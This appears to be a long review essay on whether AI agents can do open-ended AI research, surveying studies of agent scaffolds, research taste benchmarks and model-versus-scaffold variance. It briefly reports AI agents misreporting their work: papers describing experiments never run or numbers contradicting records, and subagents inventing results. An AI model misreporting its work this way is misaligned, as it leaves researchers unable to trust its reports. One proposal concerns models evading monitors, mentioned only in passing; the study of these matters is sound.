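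In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a scaffold that accepts models from different developers. Each agent had $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits, web access, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and delegate work to subagents (copies of the model, each with its own context). One subagent reviewed each draft, seeing only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services. The researchers gave the agents general advice on machine-learning research but no hints about either question, so their scaffold was content-free.

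### What the reviewers objected to

The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject").

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, saw no principled reason for the agent's choice of five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look better than it was. Changing weights worked no better than an existing method when both had the same capacity, according to the paper's own main result.

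Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the TabPFN paper's logic. The agent had tried a few internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", but confirmed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent instead proposed an alarm based only on the network's predictions, which Nguyen considered close to a copy of published methods. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes.

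The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers had to fix. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents did worse once those hypotheses failed. Africa observed that the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

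### The 48-hour minimum

In pilot runs, agents committed to an approach too early. Kirgis and colleagues therefore barred agents from starting to write their papers during the first 48 hours unless a subagent rated their exploration as sufficient.

The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tested the first one quickly, saw some positive results, ignored the other two and settled on its approach after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but it never changed direction again and wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

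Both agents rejected ideas after small experiments on data they had written themselves, picked by hand or altered artificially. Small experiments often miss real effects. Suppose one of six ideas works, but a quick test has a 30% chance of showing it. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard the good one 70% of the time, however sensible its list was. A larger test with a 90% chance of detecting the effect would reduce that to 10%. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one.

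The minimum did not produce more exploration, but it was a weak test of whether compulsory exploration would help. It only restricted when the agent could start writing, so an agent could comply by running more experiments on an idea it had already chosen. A copy of the same model could also waive the rule. The binding protocols in the data-selection study applied to every experiment, and they did change what the agent tried. An equivalent rule here might require the agent to test three different approaches on real data before it dropped any of them.

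### Bad reviews and unspent money

The review subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It identified many of the flaws the experts later raised. It called the personality traits "hand-picked" and anticipated Nguyen's main criticism, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that internal signals offer no advantage.

This suggests that Opus had some judgement it didn't use while running the project, since it could recognise the central flaw when its only job was to review a finished paper. But its reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important, responding by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

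Both agents had enough money left to start again. The personality agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent spent 41%, leaving each with more than $1,700. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

As the original deadline approached, both agents reported that their papers were still below the standard for acceptance and listed what they would do with more time. The researchers then gave them another 24 hours. The personality agent used nine of those hours to test a new method on three powerful GPUs, a bold attempt that it could easily have made several days earlier. The method failed decisively. With two hours left, the TabPFN agent submitted another draft that its reviewer rated a weak reject.

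### More reasoning, a rewritten scaffold and a second model

The pilot runs used the same two questions and the same model, but with its extended reasoning switched off. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improved the results. It probably did help, especially with the literature and the writing, though it didn't stop the agents from committing too early. How much it helped is unclear, because the researchers also revised the scaffold between the pilots and the main runs and didn't send the pilot papers to the outside reviewers.

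For part of that revision, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, the pilot results, a full log and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to improve the scaffold. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single run and swapped one rule of thumb for another, but none of its changes seemed to address the main problems. This is weak evidence that no better scaffold exists, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and those limits may have affected its work on the scaffold. The limits were also why the researchers did not use it as the research agent.

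Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This setup removed several scaffold problems that could explain a poor result. The agent reread its instructions at every turn, so it was less likely to lose them. If it stopped with time and money left, an outer loop had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work with the review.

This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying different hypotheses and began a larger test of its chosen solution only when most of the money was gone. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts. The paper had no novel contribution, its experiments were again too small, and its main finding was negative. However, the agent found and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the Opus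 agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

The rerun changed both the model and the scaffold, so it shows that the poor result wasn't specific to OpenClaw or Opus, but not how much either one contributed. It also weakens the idea that agents only need to explore for longer, because GPT-5.6 Sol used much more of its budget on exploration than Opus had and then had too little left to test its best idea properly.

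### The case for blaming the scaffold

A serious fault in OpenClaw, a conflict with Anthropic's reasoning models, kept crashing the session. The researchers' fix restarted the agent with a pointer to its files and a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered, because the number differed greatly between the runs while the quality of the papers did not. But they compared only two runs, which had different questions, and the one with more resets got the lower grade.

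In the studies of clean restarts, losing the conversation often helped agents find a new approach. The TabPFN agent went through 14 accidental restarts without finding one. One likely reason is that its files recorded which approaches had failed and the paper's planned argument. The scaffold also had no score for comparing a new attempt with the old one.

Agents also lost track of their instructions as the software condensed their growing histories. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used its paid credit for the best outside reviewing service. A scaffold that repeated the rules at each step might have prevented some of this, although the Codex agent's paper also had formatting problems.

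The task may have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. That made a paper on why the task was impossible a natural choice for the TabPFN agent. But it doesn't explain why the agent gave up on a positive result with more than 100 hours left.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the scaffold did not prevent backtracking, because the agents could have started subagents with no knowledge of the failed approaches. The agents used subagents for other work but rarely to start again. However, agents in other studies often ignored optional skills and research advice, so making a tool available doesn't show what a model would do if the scaffold required it to use the tool.

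A reader's comment on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about the study, broadens the scaffold argument by claiming that budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. But the study's scaffold supported all three, with a running account of time and money, a minimum period before writing and a reviewer that kept rejecting the drafts, so the agents had the information they needed to change course but didn't act on it.

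Before the experiments, the researchers asked twelve collaborators to suppose that an agent had failed to reach even a moderate standard, and to say whether a stronger scaffold for current models could have fixed the cause. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. Their other forecasts were of mixed accuracy. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine wrongly expected them to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgement as the most likely obstacle to a paper good enough for acceptance.

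The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of them were co-authors of the study. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked, in an aside not meant for the formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer without their own paper on the question could not have had that objection. Most of the criticisms don't depend on the graders preferring their own approach, though. For example, any careful reviewer could object to drawing a general conclusion from a few failed signals.

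Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they call the findings tentative. Their team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs, and collaborators who read them disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had stuck to their first conclusions. The study has five runs, including the pilots.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a minimum exploration time, extra advice, more reasoning, AI reviewers, more time and a different scaffold, and none of these produced a good paper. This is evidence against the idea that the scaffold hid the agents' ability because it lacked something simple. A scaffold that makes agents compare approaches at a realistic scale and then start again from the most promising one might still help.

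### ResearchGym and the value of a hint

One way to separate choosing a direction from carrying it out is to tell the agent which direction works. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) did this with five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. It kept each paper's data, tests and older methods but removed the new method. The agent had to invent one that beat the strongest older method (the baseline).

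In the main experiment, GPT-5 worked in a ReAct scaffold with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the baseline in one of 15 runs. That run, on a task about explaining the predictions of networks that read time series, improved on the baseline by 11.5% averaged over two measures. It scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the 0.463 of the method the researchers had withheld, but 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573.

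When Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, the results didn't improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. Their ideas were also very similar. In more than 20 runs on a continual-learning task, every agent combined small add-on sets of weights with a penalty for forgetting earlier tasks, though they gave this approach various names. The agents rarely looked for inspiration in the literature, even though the prompt strongly encouraged it, and they often seemed to take their approach from the older methods in the code.

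The researchers also tried two commercial scaffolds, a tool for running experiments in parallel, and a hint describing the core idea of the withheld method. In the table, a score of 1 means performance equal to the withheld method's, and the baselines average about 0.95.

| Set-up | Average score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain scaffold | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 with a hint | 0.53 | 56.2% |
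| GPT-5 with parallel jobs | 0.13 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 0.24 | 43.2% |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude from the results with the hint that execution was a greater obstacle than ideas. On the continual-learning task, the agent implemented the suggested method faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline. On a task about training agents to move simulated bodies, it understood the hint, but its code for generating extra training data never produced any.

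The hint may still have helped. The average score rose from 0.39 to 0.53, and on a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.83 with the hint, compared with 0.49 in its best run without one. But the hinted results seem to come from one run per task, and scores varied enormously between runs. The experiment shows that GPT-5 often couldn't use a good direction when given one, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it could have chosen one.

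Changing the scaffold did not consistently help. The tool for parallel jobs was meant to let the agent test more ideas, but in one run the agent mistook empty logs for a failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes. Two tree-search systems, AI Scientist-v2 and ML-Master, also did poorly. Codex did better than the plain scaffold, but it ran a newer model with twice the time and money.

Poor execution was much less of a problem in the CRUX runs several months later. Opus 4.8 could run its experiments reliably, which made its weaknesses in judging and replacing ideas easier to see. Giving the agent the general idea behind the authors' method as a hint would be a useful test there too. If it could then write an acceptable paper, its main weakness would be finding a research direction. If it still tested the idea on five hand-picked examples, poor experimental design would be at least as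 important.

### Newer agents

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes an October 2026 test that gave agents the research direction from the start. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up one of their own papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all of the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

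Meeting every condition is a strict requirement, but the integrity failures would be serious even under a looser one. In CRUX, by contrast, the researchers found no misrepresented results in the final papers. The OpenClaw agents were explicitly told to double-check their subagents' work, and they caught five cases of invented or misreported results. That instruction may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches a similarly negative verdict from early results on InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI.

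Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 with improved scaffolds. None of their first five runs changed only the scaffold.

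## Direct tests of research judgement

A six-day project tests an agent's judgement together with its coding, its memory and its use of time. If scaffolds hide good judgement, that judgement should be easier to see in tests that remove most of the other work. Researchers published four such tests between August and November 2026, ranging from choosing the next experiment on a given problem to choosing the problem itself.

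### TasteVal: choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, reads the task, describes an experiment in ordinary language, studies the results and decides what to try next. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. It may not suggest experiments or interpret results, and it rejects any description so vague that it would have to make research decisions itself.

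The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research and development. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret but have published a similar, unused task. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The aim is for a small language model trained on the selection to predict clean text well in all nine. A sensible first experiment would be to take an equal share from each language without filtering, as a baseline for later filters. Each run gets 40 hours of computing time on one GPU.

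The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading on the topic. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. To compare a model with it, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

Both figures are the hours it took to reach the lower of the two final scores, and the run with the lower score counts as having used all 40. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

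Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 reached 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but both intervals include 1, so these two models may be no better than the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that.

Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, Opus 5.5 finished at 1.14. Progress often slows towards the end of a run, so a small lead in score can correspond to a lead of many GPU hours. Opus 5.5 was therefore much faster than the best experts but finished with only a slightly higher score.

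The models succeeded without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. No human submission did either, and 72% of the human submissions combined existing methods. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

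TasteVal's tasks specify the problem, so they measure how well a model chooses experiments and when it drops an approach, but not whether it can find a problem worth solving.

### Scaffold changes in TasteVal

Most models worked in a plain ReAct scaffold with web search and a place for notes but no planning phase. They could not stop before the budget ran out, which ruled out the early stopping that held back some Kaggle agents.

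To test whether this arrangement hid some of the models' judgement, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 write and run its own experiments in Claude Code. Its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it got when directing a separate Coder, even though the single agent launched about three times as many training runs and scored its work about half as often. Having to write the code evidently didn't stop Opus 4.8 from choosing experiments well, though the interval for the ratio of the two multipliers (0.69 to 1.67) allows a moderate effect in either direction.

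A second scaffold change was close to a required planning step. While an experiment ran, Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle. It used the time to predict results in numbers, set conditions for cancelling experiments and search the literature more widely. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as under the standard scaffold at the same reasoning setting, but the run cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. The multiplier also rose with the ordinary reasoning setting, from 0.58 at low effort to 1.29 at the maximum, so a test at low effort would clearly have understated what Opus 5.0 could do.

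Removing validation scores had a larger effect. In modified versions of four tasks, the Researcher received no validation scores and knew that a hidden test existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with scores, so comparing the models with them is unfair to the models. Still, a drop of about half in both models suggests that much of their apparent judgement depends on quick feedback.

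Models are less reliable when they have to judge an experiment before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. The trend in the models' errors suggests that they are about halfway between the accuracy of assuming the score won't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

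### SnyderBench: designing a study and choosing its question

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, let the model choose the problem. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, each with an important question and a credible design to answer it. Each model made 15 attempts and was given summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples of good taste.

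PhD candidates and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would reveal more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is weak evidence of cause and effect because those states differ in many other ways. Almost all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. They looked for natural experiments, where something close to chance determines which places or people a policy reaches. But graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions.

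Both results need some discounting. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of design have risen since, so the models had a lower standard to meet on design than on questions. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be clear enough for a model to aim at, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it.

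The benchmark compares models, not scaffolds. The models all saw examples of good questions and good designs. With this help, the newer models produced better designs but mostly not better questions. Hall and Myers did not report what the models would have proposed without the examples, or after first listing and comparing several questions.

### TASTE: choosing between two proposals

A model might recognise a good research direction even if it doesn't propose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this by showing models two AI safety proposals and asking which one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. One would measure whether a model can evade its monitors more easily after seeing records of the monitors' past behaviour.

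Ten researchers supplied the answers by scoring proposals from 1 to 5. Their initial preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the final 92 pairs.

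Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, where guessing would score 50%. This is weak evidence of any ability, because the standard error from guessing on 92 pairs is about five points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the difference is only 11 pairs.

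The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four proposals each appear in ten of the pairs. On the 52 pairs without these proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the human estimate is about 70%.

Baig and colleagues tried several prompts. The standard one included the scoring rubric the researchers had used, and some versions added examples of the researchers' past scores and comments. The table shows the accuracy of five models, in per cent.

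| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

The rubric describes what the researchers valued without revealing any answers, and it raised all five scores. The examples helped some models and hurt others. Models given examples often relied on crude rules in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

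The standard prompt also had the model predict one researcher's opinion, which isn't quite the same as using its own judgement. When the models were asked for their own views instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, Fable 5's stayed at 60%, and Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%.

One of the models' faults looks like a spurious failure in METR's sense. Every proposal answered a question, and under the rubric, readers were not supposed to judge how well it did so, but models often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. The gain amounts to only about three pairs, but it suggests that the question was distracting the models from the quality of the research.

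Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was swapped. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 two-choice questions, addresses the same problem by counting an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders.

The models answered in a single reply, with a justification of about 100 words. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before their discussions. Those discussions improved agreement among the researchers, but the models had no similar chance to debate a pair and revise their answers. A reader's comment on the forum version of *TASTE* mentioned web search and doubted that either the models or the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

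### IdeaTaste: comparing proposals with later papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents' research proposals against later papers rather than by ratings. The agents were given the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the researchers checked how many of the ideas in 11,566 papers from 2026 appeared among them.

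A language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a paper and a proposal agreed under each heading. Rare matches count for more, with a weight of

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers match another on the problem but only 4% on the approach, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6.

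On average, the agents reached 18% of the level at which the human papers matched each other's ideas, and 26% for choice of literature. Their broad directions were much closer. Zhong, Xu and colleagues labelled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research by task and method. Agents with assigned topics and access to each other's earlier proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, and about half of the task-method combinations. They rarely arrived at the same concrete approach.

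Zhong, Xu and colleagues conclude that models have less trouble finding directions than turning them into approaches. This pattern partly reflects the measure, because an approach is more specific than a problem and human papers seldom match each other's approaches either. The agents were also far behind on specific problems, where a match requires finding the same gap in what is known, which is much harder than sharing a broad task such as "equation discovery". When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose freely in automated research, it matched 2% of the human papers' problems, while other human papers matched 19%.

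The agents worked in a ReAct scaffold with 20 steps, and their prompt already included instructions to plan by writing down a hypothesis early, searching for evidence against it, and moving to a different gap if it failed. Zhong, Xu and colleagues did not test the agents without this planning, so its effect is unknown. They varied the information that agents received by adding an assigned topic, a map of the field's most common tasks and methods, or other agents' proposals.

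These additions changed the variety of the ideas far more than their agreement with human work. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in automated research, assigning topics and showing agents each other's proposals raised the diversity score from 13% to 63%, but idea matching only rose from 2.2% to 2.3%. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap with human researchers. The scaffold was therefore hiding variety, as in the Kaggle experiments, but the extra variety did not bring the agents closer to what researchers chose. None of the six was a top-of-the-range model, so the strongest models might do better.

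### Whether resembling human research is the right standard

A proposal can differ from every later paper and still be good. One 2026 paper dealt with models that keep only some of their parts in fast memory and lose time fetching the rest. Its solution was to retrain the model to reuse the parts already in fast memory. An agent proposed predicting which parts the model would need and fetching them early. The agent's proposal counts as a miss on approach, though both ideas are reasonable.

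A community's choices also reflect fashion, funding and the other papers its members read during 2026, which the agents could not see. An agent would get credit for predicting a popular but mediocre idea, but none for an excellent idea that nobody else had. Zhong, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a high match doesn't imply high quality. For example, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

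Those reviewers scored 192 documents without being told which came from people. The human papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and the AI proposals averaged 39. The largest gap was in expected success, where the human papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Proposals with no human counterpart scored only slightly lower overall than those with one (38 against 39), but reviewers thought them less likely to succeed (47 against 54). This is some evidence that proposals lacked a counterpart partly because their ideas were weaker, and not just because AI and human preferences differ. But reviewers saw each document's abstract, and a published paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked. They also recognised 86% of the proposals as written by AI.

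How closely models' ideas resemble human ones is a better measure of their range than of their quality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the prior work behind real papers and found that their ideas mostly combined and synthesised existing work, while the human ideas covered many more kinds of contribution.

### The pattern across levels

The under-elicitation hypothesis predicts that a model's judgement will improve when it no longer has to write code. Models have considerable judgement at the level of experiments, but Opus 4.8 showed about as much in an ordinary coding agent as it did without having to write code. A plain scaffold was enough as long as it kept the agent working and returned a reliable score. The need for a reliable score helps explain why agents that do well on problems like TasteVal's can still fail on a six-day project, where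 they have to judge for themselves whether an approach is promising.

Models still judge problems and whole proposals poorly when they only have to choose between two short texts, so neither the burden of coding nor a search that ends too early can explain this weakness. IdeaTaste's agents found broad directions more easily than approaches, but that doesn't necessarily conflict with this finding. IdeaTaste measures whether an approach matches the one people chose, while TasteVal and SnyderBench measure whether an approach works or would answer the question. A model could therefore design a good study and still score poorly on IdeaTaste because people chose a different approach.

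Prompts affect scores here too. On TASTE, adding a rubric or rewording the prompt changed some models' scores by more than ten points, a large part of the estimated gap to human researchers. A single prompt can therefore understate a model's judgement, but no variation brought a model up to the human estimate. The tests also included few real planning aids. The forced thinking that may have helped Opus 5.0 choose experiments would be easy to add to TASTE or SnyderBench. Adding it would show whether models also choose better problems when they have to compare them at length.

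## How much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Most tests of research judgement compare models without varying the scaffold. Other researchers have run several models in several scaffolds and calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from each. The model's share is usually much larger. This seems to count against the under-elicitation hypothesis, although the shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers included, and few of the scaffolds are known to have had a planning phase.

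### Calculating the shares

The simplest method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + pairing effect

The model effect is the difference between a model's average across all scaffolds and the overall average. The scaffold effect is the difference between a scaffold's average across all models and the overall average. The pairing effect is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and the other two effects, for example because a scaffold suits one model especially well. Each effect's share of the variance is the sum of its squares over all the scores, divided by the total for all three effects.

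Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in one scaffold and 22, 42 and 62 in another. The overall average is 41. The models average 21, 41 and 61, so their squared effects add up to 2 × (20² + 0² + 20²) = 1,600. The scaffolds average 40 and 42, so their squared effects add up to 6 × 1² = 6. There is no pairing effect because every model scores 2 points higher in the second scaffold. The scaffold's share of the total is therefore 6/1,606, or about 0.4%.

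### Scientific tasks in two basic scaffolds

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports one of the smallest shares of performance coming from the scaffold. The study covers more than 25,000 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating how a material melts, have a well-defined route to the answer, while others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of the latter, the agent has to identify the unknown ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes, with only a limited amount of sample.

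Both scaffolds are basic, and neither has a planning phase. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and actions as one stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model requests tools through a standard interface.

The researchers also tested each model on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and used the results to predict how often the agents would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Each AI model has a separate reasoning score for each domain, so the 41.4% may partly reflect differences between domains as well as between models.

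The 1.5% rests on an assumption that a scaffold helps or harms every model equally. The published scores contradict this. Averaged over the study's 17 sets of tasks, they are:

| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

On a task that involved modeling a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 with ReAct and got a perfect score with tool calling. Applying the simple method above to these six averages gives a share of 77% for the model, 5% for the scaffold and 18% for the pairing.

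The likely reason is formatting. Expert annotators counted 100 syntax errors by GPT-4o with ReAct and 20 with tool calling, and GPT-OSS-120B probably had even more trouble with ReAct's format. If so, ReAct hid much of what GPT-OSS-120B could do, but a planning phase would not have helped.

### Reasoning faults in the agents' records

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how the agents reasoned by having Claude label the hypotheses, tests and changes of belief in a sample of runs. In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26%. In one run, an agent retrieved 20 candidate molecules, including the correct one, then guessed without consulting the list.

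The researchers conclude that these faults belong to the models and that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair them". However, this analysis covers only ReAct runs, because those contain explicit reasoning. Two experts annotated 773 runs from both scaffolds by hand, and in those runs the scaffold seemed to affect planning. Sonnet stated an explicit plan 240 times with ReAct and 34 times with tool calling, although it may have planned without writing the plan down. Its average score was nearly the same with both scaffolds.

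Another experiment better supports the researchers' conclusion. They started new runs with steps from an earlier successful run. On the more routine tasks, one or two steps raised the success rate. On the harder tasks, which were identifying ions, working out a molecule's structure and planning a chemical synthesis, it rose only when agents received nearly the whole successful run. But neither scaffold required agents to compare hypotheses before testing one or to account for every result, and giving them another run's first steps is different from requiring this.

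### Coding agents on public leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed many more scaffolds by using results that developers had already published. The main source is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its code change passes the project's hidden tests. Bulut's statistical model adds up abilities instead of scores:

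log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pairing − difficulty of the task

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%.

Across all 166 runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing for 9%. Bulut doesn't trust this split, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a company tests a new model only in its own new scaffold and gets a high score, either could be responsible. The data can't separate the two effects in such cases, so the split depends largely on the method's assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison across benchmarks, where most scaffolds occur in only one benchmark.

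Bulut therefore repeatedly removed models that appeared in only one scaffold and scaffolds with only one model, until every remaining model and scaffold had at least two partners. In the remaining 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds, the model's share is 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%. This split has a better basis but is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39% and just includes the figure for the full sample. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal whose leaderboard mixes models and scaffolds more thoroughly, the shares are 88%, 8% and 4%.

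Even a 14% share can matter in practice. In the 35 runs, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average adds 0.92 to the log-odds of success, enough to raise a 50% chance of succeeding on a task to 72%. The scaffolds' share is small because the models differ much more than the scaffolds do.

The leaderboards also can't show what caused the differences in scores, because each team chose its model and scaffold together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got its best result in EPAM's scaffold, resolving 53% of issues, but GPT-4o resolved only 26% there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Some of the variation attributed to model-scaffold pairings also comes from chance or unrecorded differences, since repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold varied by more than measurement error.

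### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Starace avoided the gaps in the leaderboards by running all five models in all three scaffolds, on 139 questions from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct, and the second was the one described earlier, in which the model writes a plan before it executes anything. In the third, a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out, and a rater can send the answer back for more work.

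The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. It excludes runs affected by a bug in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, then executor | Planner, actor and rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 24 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 71 | 74 |
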